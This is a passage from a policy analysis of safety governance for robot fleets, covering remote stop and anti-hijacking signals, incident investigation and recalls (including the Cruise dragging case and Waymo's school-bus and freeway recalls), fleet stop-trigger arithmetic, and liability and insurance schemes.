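| The network fails | Nothing happens | All the robots affected stop |

Requiring permission gives better protection against a hijacker who jams the radio, but it makes stoppages like the one in Wuhan more likely. Much depends on how long each permission lasts. If it lasts 24 hours, a network failure of a few hours doesn't stop any robots, but hijacked robots could run for most of a day. If it lasts ten seconds, almost any hijacking ends quickly, but all the robots stop working whenever the network drops out.

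For the 99,500 ordinary robots, stopping on command seems the better choice, since a needless mass stoppage is more likely than a jammed signal. The maker could limit the damage from a stolen key by dividing the fleet among 100 keys. Each key would cover about 1,000 robots, with about 460 typically working at once. Stopping the whole fleet would then take longer, and dividing it would not help if all 100 keys were stored on the same server.

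A hijacked robot is more dangerous to the plants than a stopped one, so their robots should run only while they receive a permission signal. A short-range transmitter in the tank area, wired to the control room and connected to nothing else, could send the signal every few seconds. If the signal stopped, the robots would stop as the barrier plan prescribes. A hijacked robot might keep running, so a separate circuit would cut the power to its motors a few seconds later regardless. Someone outside the fence could still jam the signal and stop all 50 robots. The plant should be able to cope with that, because the barrier plan already provides staff to make the tanks safe by hand.

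## Investigating failures and stopping a fleet

A remote stop is useful only if someone knows when to use it. This requires learning of dangerous events early, including ones that hurt nobody, and quickly working out whether other robots could do the same thing. Aviation has a very good system for this. Robotics has a few parts of such a system, nearly all for cars.

### How aviation learns from accidents

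When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads the investigation, not the FAA, which approved the aircraft. The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Transportation Department, which also contains the FAA, but a 1974 law made it fully independent. The separation matters because the regulator may share the blame. If the FAA had led an investigation into the 737 MAX crashes, it would have had to judge its own decision to delegate so much of the certification work to Boeing.

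Investigators still need the manufacturer's help, since nobody else knows the aircraft so well. The NTSB makes the manufacturer and the airline "parties" to the investigation, which means they supply engineers and data but don't write the conclusions. It doesn't accept lawyers or insurers as parties. Under international rules, an investigation's purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. US law supports this by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. The NTSB may publish a transcript of a cockpit recording but not the recording itself. These protections give people less reason to hide evidence.

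The NTSB publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it can't force anyone to make them. The transportation secretary must answer a recommendation within 90 days. The NTSB publicly tracks every recommendation and marks the answers it finds unacceptable. The weakness of this process is that a major investigation often takes more than a year.

Aviation also collects reports of accidents that almost happened. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA set up a reporting system in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the system in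 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and it didn't involve a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports, but because they are voluntary, they can't show how often something happens.

### Why nuclear operators let their peers inspect them

After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other plants spends roughly two weeks watching how a plant works. INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but the industry's chief executives hear them together as a group.

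Operators accepted this because an accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power for all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Operators also had a financial incentive, because the industry's own insurer required membership and considered the ratings when setting premiums.

Peer pressure worked less well on its own. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and its two top executives soon left.

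If China did suspend robotaxi authorisations for the whole industry after the stoppage in Wuhan, robot makers have a similar reason to watch each other. But robot makers compete for customers, while most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and could share their mistakes with each other without losing business. The most useful thing for robot makers to share is often the software they most want to keep secret. Also, if ratings are secret, a town can't use them to find out how well a nearby plant is run.

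### What robotics has

The closest thing to a national reporting system for robots covers only vehicles. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, applies to crashes in which an automated driving system was on in the 30 seconds beforehand. Companies must report such a crash within five days if someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was hit, an airbag went off or a vehicle was towed. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report. A company that fails to report can face civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

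The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so a robotaxi that drives through a building site without touching anything or blocks an ambulance doesn't count. Companies must name the software version in a report, but they may ask NHTSA to keep both the version and their description of what happened confidential, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether ten crashes came from one release. Consumer Reports also complains in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* that the amended order does little about companies that report too few crashes.

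| Reporting system | Events it covers | Deadline | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on automated vehicles | Crashes | Five days, or monthly for less serious crashes | Near misses, stoppages and all other robots |
| US workplace-safety rules | Deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes | 8 hours for a death, 24 for the rest | Usually the robot's software version |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Machinery, until matching rules apply |
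| Voluntary databases, such as the AI Incident Database | Whatever people submit, mostly news stories | None | Events that never made the news |

If humanoids from the example fleet injured workers in ten warehouses on the same day, the ten employers would report separately to the US workplace-safety agency. The forms would not require them to mention that all ten robots had installed the same update the night before. In the EU, the planned rules for machinery may not cover the valve controller.

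The NTSB has begun to fill part of the gap for cars. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a crash-free incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, but the worker answered "No" and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them behind the Waymo. The NTSB has made Waymo and the school district parties to its investigation and intends to recommend changes.

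No independent body has a clear duty to investigate failures of humanoid robots. The independent Chemical Safety Board, which the White House proposed closing in 2025, could investigate a chlorine release at an American plant. But because it investigates chemical accidents, it would have no reason to hear about a robot that tried to open a locked valve and failed.

### The end of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond by pulling over out of traffic. The car drove on for about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour, dragging her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Pulling over usually puts a car in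 a safe state, but here it did more harm than staying put would have, and Cruise's other cars ran the same software.

Cruise's staff met several regulators and city officials the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, the staff at the meetings meant to show the full video and let officials see the dragging for themselves. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody at Cruise told them what they had missed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it received the full version only on 13 October. Cruise disputed this. The company gave journalists a version that left out the dragging, and its first two written reports to NHTSA didn't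 mention it.

On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. The chief executive resigned, and the company later dismissed nine other senior staff.

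The report Cruise commissioned from Quinn Emanuel, published in January 2024, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators but did not find that staff had meant to deceive them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. Companies can learn a lot from reports they commission, but this contrast is a good reason for the public not to rely on them.

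Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. The total of about $2.1 million was tiny next to the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company. The suspension hurt Cruise far more, since the company never again carried the public without a driver. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

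The DMV's main problem was that it depended on the company it was investigating for information about the crash. After an air crash, the NTSB takes the recorders to its own laboratory. A robot regulator could require makers to preserve a robot's recordings after any dangerous event and send a full copy directly to the investigator within hours, before anyone at the company decides what to show.

### When the repair is an update

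In an ordinary car recall, the manufacturer decides that a part has a safety defect, tells NHTSA within five working days and offers a free repair. Many owners never bring their cars in. Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update all of them remotely, so the repair may be complete before the recall starts.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how Waymo corrected a software fault involving school buses before deciding to hold a recall. Waymo's cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements, and some that had stopped for a school bus then moved off again to get out of its way. Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September, began installing a correction on 5 November and finished updating the 3,067 affected cars on 17 November. It decided to hold a recall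 on 2 December.

The Austin school district reported five more incidents that November after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). NHTSA did not open an inquiry into whether the repair had worked until November 2026, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Incidents may have continued partly because correcting the cars' software doesn't prevent mistakes by the remote workers who assist them, such as the one in January.

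Waymo carried out a recall over flooded roads faster because it didn't wait for a repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted all 3,791 cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads that might flood. Waymo was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the report.

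NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. In the May cases, the cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April cases and again on 19 May. It began installing an update on 16 June, and the filing NHTSA received the next day described the repair in little more than a sentence. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports 11 more incidents in which cars entered closed lanes, between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in those 11.

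Nine days was too short to show that the June update worked. The 13 cases came at a rate of about ten a month. By the rule of three, Waymo would need three months of normal freeway driving without a case to show with 95% confidence that an update had reduced the rate to one a month or less. Even that is optimistic, because the cases came in clusters and long quiet spells could happen by chance. Waymo could collect this evidence more safely with a human at the wheel.

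In November Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo finished the update for it on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and as of 30 November the only remedy was to keep the vehicles off freeways.

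A software recall gives the public a dated account of what went wrong. Baidu never provided one after its cars stopped in Wuhan. But a recall doesn't show that the repair works. A regulator could require the maker to name a test in advance, such as a maximum number of illegal passes per 10,000 school buses, and to report the result three months later.

### Who can order a stop

| Power | Who holds it | Evidence needed | Speed in actual cases |
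|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding aircraft | The FAA | An unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design | Boeing 787: nine days after the first battery fire |
| Suspending or restricting a permit | California's DMV | An unreasonable risk to the public | Cruise: 22 days. Waymo on freeways: two to six days |
| Recall | The manufacturer, or NHTSA after an investigation | A safety defect | Waymo and floods: four days. Waymo and school buses: 71 days |
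| Voluntary restriction | The company | Whatever convinces its managers | Waymo and floods: the same day |

The FAA can ground an aircraft before it knows what caused a failure. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked Boeing 787, and nine days later another overheated in flight. The FAA grounded the American 787s that day, although nobody had died and the cause was unknown, and other countries followed. The FAA was slower with the 737 MAX, grounding it three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

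California's order against Waymo was narrower than the one against Cruise. It took effect on 11 November 2026 and banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but still allowed them on ordinary streets. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from cars repeatedly entering building sites, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the latest building-site case to 5 November, while Waymo's recall papers list three on 9 November, so the table gives a range. The department didn't announce the order until 17 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), so people working on the roads had no public notice of the danger for those six days.

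A state permit applies only within that state, so the California DMV couldn't have made Waymo leave freeways in its other markets. Waymo chose to do that itself, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A recall also doesn't necessarily take cars off the road, since owners are usually allowed to keep driving them.

No American agency can ground a fleet of humanoids the way regulators can ground aircraft. OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, has to ask a court for an order even when workers are in imminent danger. A British inspector can stop dangerous work immediately, but only at the site in question. European authorities can order a product off the market, but that power is better suited to removing defective appliances from sale than to stopping 46,000 robots in the middle of a shift. The simplest solution is probably to make compliance with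 stop orders a condition of a robot's approval.

### A trigger rule for the example fleet

The regulator should decide in advance what evidence would require stopping which robots, because the maker will have strong reasons to argue for another day to collect data. A rule for the example fleet could have three stages.

| What happens | What stops | Who decides | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
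| A robot tries to open a wrong valve | Robots near the tanks at that plant | Nobody; it is automatic | Ten a year across the ten plants |
| The same happens at two plants within 24 hours | All 500 plant robots | Nobody; it is automatic | One in four years |
| Robots anywhere commit eight dangerous acts in a day | All 100,000, in stages | The regulator's duty officer, within an hour | One in 140 years |

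The safety case allows each plant one wrong-valve attempt a year, so if each stop lasts two days, the plants lose about half a per cent of their robots' time near the tanks. If a bad release raised the rate of attempts a hundredfold at all ten plants, the first attempt would come after about nine hours on average and one at another plant about ten hours later, so the rule would usually stop all 500 robots within a day. The rule would be too slow against a hijacker who opened valves at every plant in the same minute, and only the locks and shut-off valves could help then.

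Suppose that robots normally commit one dangerous act per million hours, such as swinging a heavy load at someone. The whole fleet would then commit 400 a year, or 1.1 a day. It would reach a limit of five a day by chance about twice a year, and a limit of eight about once in 140 years. If a bad release made such acts 20 times as common, the fleet would reach five in about five and a half hours and eight in about nine. The limit of five would therefore trigger only a little more than three hours sooner, but would cause some 270 times as many false alarms.

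Those false alarms would hurt people. If stopping a robot seriously injures someone once in 100,000 times, for instance because the robot falls on a bystander, stopping the 46,000 robots at work at a typical moment causes 0.46 injuries on average. The bad release causes about 22 dangerous acts a day. If a tenth of them injure someone and the maker needs three days to remove the release, stopping the fleet prevents about 6.6 injuries, so it is worthwhile if the alarm has at least a 7% chance of being real.

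If such a release happens once in ten years, an alarm set to sound at eight acts a day would indicate a real fault about 93% of the time. An alarm set at five a day would do so only about 5% of the time, so stopping the fleet whenever it sounded would do more harm than good. By the same arithmetic, sensitive alarms are better at the plants, because stopping the roughly 230 robots at work there would cause about 0.002 injuries, while missing a real fault could kill the people of a town.

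These calculations assume that normal incidents are independent. A heatwave or a blackout could cause eight incidents in a day even if nothing is wrong with the software, so a person should confirm the largest stop. The rule would also miss a bad release that had reached only 1,000 robots, since even at 20 times the usual rate those robots would commit about one dangerous act every five days. To catch such a release, the maker would also have to compare each update group with the rest of the fleet.

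Stopping a fleet in stages does less harm than stopping it all at once. Robots could first put down what they are carrying and move away from people, and hospitals could have an hour to find staff to replace them. Often it would be enough to restrict the robots, as when Waymo kept its cars off roads that might flood. If the dangerous acts all involved lifting, the robots could keep sweeping floors.

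An automatic trigger also gives plants a reason to hide near misses, because they lose two days of work for each one they report. The locks should therefore record attempts automatically and send the records straight to the investigator. Reports from workers should go to a separate body, as pilots' reports go to NASA, and should not count towards the trigger.

Before restarting a fleet, the maker should have to show what went wrong and demonstrate, first on a small group of robots, that the correction works. Sometimes nobody will find the cause. The Boeing 787 returned to service after more than three months even though investigators still couldn't explain its battery failures. Boeing had redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box that vented smoke outside the aircraft, so that another fire could not spread. Similarly, a chlorine plant that couldn't explain its robots' failure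 could bring them back after removing the valve handles, so that the robots couldn't turn the valves.

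## Paying for a catastrophe: liability and insurance

Stopping a fleet prevents further harm, but the people already hurt still need compensation. Expecting to pay it should also make companies more careful. Courts and insurers handle both compensation and deterrence reasonably well for ordinary accidents but rather badly for catastrophes, which is why American nuclear power has its own liability system.

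### Why lawsuits deter catastrophes poorly

A company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose a robot maker worth $500 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 billion disaster. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so society would gain from any precaution that prevented the disaster for less than that. But the maker can lose only its $500 million, an expected loss of $500,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to spend more than $500,000 a year on prevention.

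In 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. Insured losses came to about $230 million, but the depot's owner had only $1 million of liability insurance. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, one insurer had dropped the company for ignoring safety recommendations, and the next one apparently never inspected the site.

Victims also have to prove what went wrong. This is hard when the cause is in a learned controller and the maker holds the records and stays silent, as Baidu did after Wuhan. If only one victim in four can prove a case, the maker expects to pay for only a quarter of the damage.

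Insurance could supply the missing money, but it works best when claims are independent. Suppose each robot in the example fleet has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing $1 million of damage. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million, and almost never more than 140. Now suppose instead that once in 1,000 years, on average, a faulty release makes every robot cause that damage at the same time. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer faces $100 billion in claims all at once.

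Insurers protect themselves from catastrophic losses by excluding them. Ordinary American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from business liability policies.

Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, but it may not help with a hijacked fleet. The law firm Browne Jacobson (2024) warns that reinsurers may treat a cyberattack on many vehicles as many separate incidents. If 1,000 hijacked cars each do £100,000 of damage, the insurer owes £100 million. A reinsurance policy that covers losses above £10 million per event would pay £90 million if the hijacking counted as one event, and nothing if it counted as 1,000.

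### How American reactor owners share the bill

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when many people thought companies wouldn't build reactors without a limit on what they might owe. The amounts below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
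| Charge after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress finds the money | Not fixed |

The owner of each reactor site buys the first layer of insurance in advance, for an average of about $1.5 million a year. After an accident, the owner bears all the legal liability to the public, even if a supplier was at fault. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that the owner must also give up most of its legal defences if the release is severe, which leaves victims with much less to prove.

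If damages exceed $500 million, owners owe an equal share of the rest for every reactor in the pool, including closed reactors that still belong to it. Owners pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years. A federal court must approve a plan for dividing the money before payments exceed 15% of the funds. Owners owe nothing above the cap. Congress has to decide whether to provide further compensation, and the act doesn't specify where that money would come from.

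Only the first layer has paid out. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families sent back what they hadn't spent. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 people and families. Claims and legal costs reached about $71 million, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

### The argument over the cap

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because reactor owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. According to the Congressional Research Service, damage to the public from Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion. If a similar accident happened at three American reactors, the cap would apply to each reactor separately and total $47.8 billion, so the owners would cover about half the damage.

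The size of the subsidy depends on how often such accidents happen. If a reactor causes $90 billion of damage once in 100,000 years of operation, the $74 billion above the cap works out to about $740,000 per reactor per year, which is small for a plant that earns hundreds of millions. If such accidents happened once in 10,000 years, it would be $7.4 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, but nobody knows the accident rate well enough to be confident in any such figure.

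Supporters of liability caps reply that in return the public gets guaranteed money, and victims don't have to wait for a court to decide who was at fault. Under unlimited liability, a company can owe more than it is able to pay. Japanese law set no limit on what the owner of the Fukushima plant owed, and the government still had to provide money.

Supporters also argue that the shared charge makes owners watch one another, since each could owe up to $166 million per reactor for an accident at another owner's plant. The history only partly supports this. Congress introduced the shared charge in 1975, at $5 million per reactor, but the owners didn't start INPO's peer inspections until Three Mile Island made them fear for the whole industry.

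The liability cap is the part of the system least worth copying. Compulsory insurance, a shared charge and a single company that must pay would all help victims even without a cap. Insurers would still limit their coverage, but the company responsible would owe the rest.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It covers products first sold on or after 9 December 2026, a start date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made one day earlier. National governments have to write the directive into their own laws by 9 December. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

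Under the directive, a maker has to compensate people for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. An online service that a robot needs to work counts as one of its components if the robot's maker controls it. An ordinary internet connection doesn't count, but a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection may be defective. A passenger hurt in a stoppage like Wuhan's could use that argument.

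A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from its own update or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A maker that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for that behaviour. If a hijacker exploits a security flaw that makes the robot defective, the maker must still compensate victims in full.

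The rules on proof partly solve the problem of the learned controller. Someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to make the company disclose evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a relevant safety rule or obviously malfunctioned. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, victims need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. For a fleet, the most useful provision may be in the directive's preamble, which says a court should be able to treat a product as defective because others from the same production series were.

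Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, wants the Commission to clarify the presumptions, and that business leaders fear more lawsuits if countries apply them differently. Their concern has some basis, since Reed Smith finds that draft laws in Finland and Sweden may make "excessive difficulties" easier to establish.

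Makers still owe nothing if they can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product. This defence could matter a great deal for learned controllers. Countries may remove it under certain conditions, and Finland does not have it.

The directive also forbids national caps on a maker's liability. Under the old law, Germany could limit liability for deaths and injuries from one defect to €85 million. But the directive doesn't require makers to carry insurance. Governments may set up schemes to compensate the victims of bankrupt makers, preferably without public money, but they don't have to. Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and they can't claim for property used solely for work. If chlorine ruined the machinery in a neighbouring factory, the factory's owner would have to rely on other law.

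### Britain's insurers pay first

Under Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If the car's owner knowingly skipped a safety-critical update, the insurer can refuse to pay the owner, but it must still pay a pedestrian the car hit.

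Victims of a driverless car therefore don't have to understand its software, and two companies that can afford experts argue over the cause instead. This arrangement is nearly untried. Licensing for driverless passenger services began only in May 2026, and the government expected the first pilot services to carry passengers later that year, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). In *Intact’s Scaife unpicks software liability in motor claims*, Hughes (2026) reports one insurance specialist's view that motor insurers aren't ready for the recovery claims.

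Insurers will need the car's data to make those claims. Hogan Lovells' *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation* explains that the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, recommended a duty to keep the data for 39 months and share it with insurers. The government accepted the duty in principle, but in early 2026 it was still considering how to impose it.

The rule leaves a gap in cover for property damage from a mass failure. The insurer's liability for such damage is limited to £1.2 million per accident, though there is no limit for deaths and injuries. The act counts causally related accidents as one. Parliament probably had pile-ups in mind, but an insurer might argue that 1,000 crashes caused by one faulty update share a single limit.

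The act covers only road vehicles. British employers must insure against injuries to their own staff, but no general rule requires a chemical plant to insure against harm its humanoid robots cause to neighbours. Parliament could extend the act's principle to such plants by requiring the plant's insurer to compensate the neighbours first and then recover the money from the robots' maker.

### Proposals for AI

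The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, while a leading centre-right member says the AI Act is enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed interest in liability rules to recent incidents with AI agents, some of which happened before any commercial release. It is still unsettled who pays for harm during testing. The product liability directive may not help someone hurt by a prototype, because it covers only products that companies have already sold or put into service.

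The law professor Gabriel Weil made a more ambitious proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, so Weil would have courts charge companies for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose a robot's mistake causes $1 million in damage but had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion. The court would add $100 million in punitive damages, the expected cost of the larger disaster. Weil would also require AI companies to carry insurance so that they could pay such awards.

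American constitutional law is a serious obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they would reach a hundred times. A jury would also have to estimate that 1%, which engineers can't do reliably. And somebody has to be hurt before anyone can sue, so the maker would pay nothing for the most informative near misses, such as when a lock stops a robot from opening a chlorine valve.

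Compulsory insurance has critics too. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers do much to make their customers safer, because insurers often lack the information or incentive to do so. The depot in West fits their argument, because the company found a less demanding insurer. A regulator could prevent that by setting the minimum cover and requiring every insurer to inspect.

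### A pool for the example fleet

If, after a catastrophe, a regulator charged up to $10,000 for each of the 100,000 robots in the example fleet, it could raise as much as $1 billion. That would pay the insured losses at West four times over. It would pay for roughly half of the damage from the 2001 explosion at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse, which killed 31 people and did about €2 billion of damage.

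The American parent company of the Bhopal plant settled for $470 million in 1989, but more than 500,000 people shared that sum, so they got less than $1,000 each on average. US transport officials value preventing one death at about $14 million. At that value, $1 billion would cover about 70 deaths, with nothing left for the injured.

Collecting the money could be harder than setting the amount. The largest American nuclear company, Constellation, runs about a fifth of the country's reactors, so most of the shared charge could still be collected if it went bankrupt. If the maker of the example fleet owns its robots and rents them out, as a robotaxi company might, it owes the entire $1 billion, and the bill would come just as a stop order had cut off its income. Adding 25,000 robots from other makers would raise the total to $1.25 billion, but only $250 million of that could be relied on if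 the large maker went bankrupt.

Members of such a pool would also police each other poorly. The small makers would have good reason to inspect the big one but little power to make it change, and the big one would have little at stake in their mistakes. Charging the robot makers' customers instead would spread the cost better. A warehouse with ten robots would owe $100,000, which many businesses could pay, but none of them could check the robots' software.

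Having much of the money in place beforehand would be safer. Each of the ten chemical plants could carry $100 million of insurance for harm to its neighbours. At the rate nuclear sites pay, about $3 a year per $1,000 of cover, each plant would pay $300,000 a year, or $6,000 for each of its 50 robots. Insurers would probably charge more at first, because humanoids have no track record. An insurer covering all ten plants could lose $1 billion to one bad software update, so it would have its own reason to insist on separate update groups.

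The second layer could come from a catastrophe bond. Investors would put up $1 billion in advance, collect interest, and lose their money if the disaster happened. If they wanted 5% a year for taking the risk, the maker would pay $50 million a year, or $500 per robot. The $1 billion would be available even if the maker went bankrupt.

If a disaster were worse than that, the government would still end up paying the rest, whether or not a law required it to. Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that governments openly accept this role for AI and charge companies a fee based on the risk. The fee would be rough, because experts would have to estimate the risk with very little data, but without a fee the government would in effect be insuring the maker for free.
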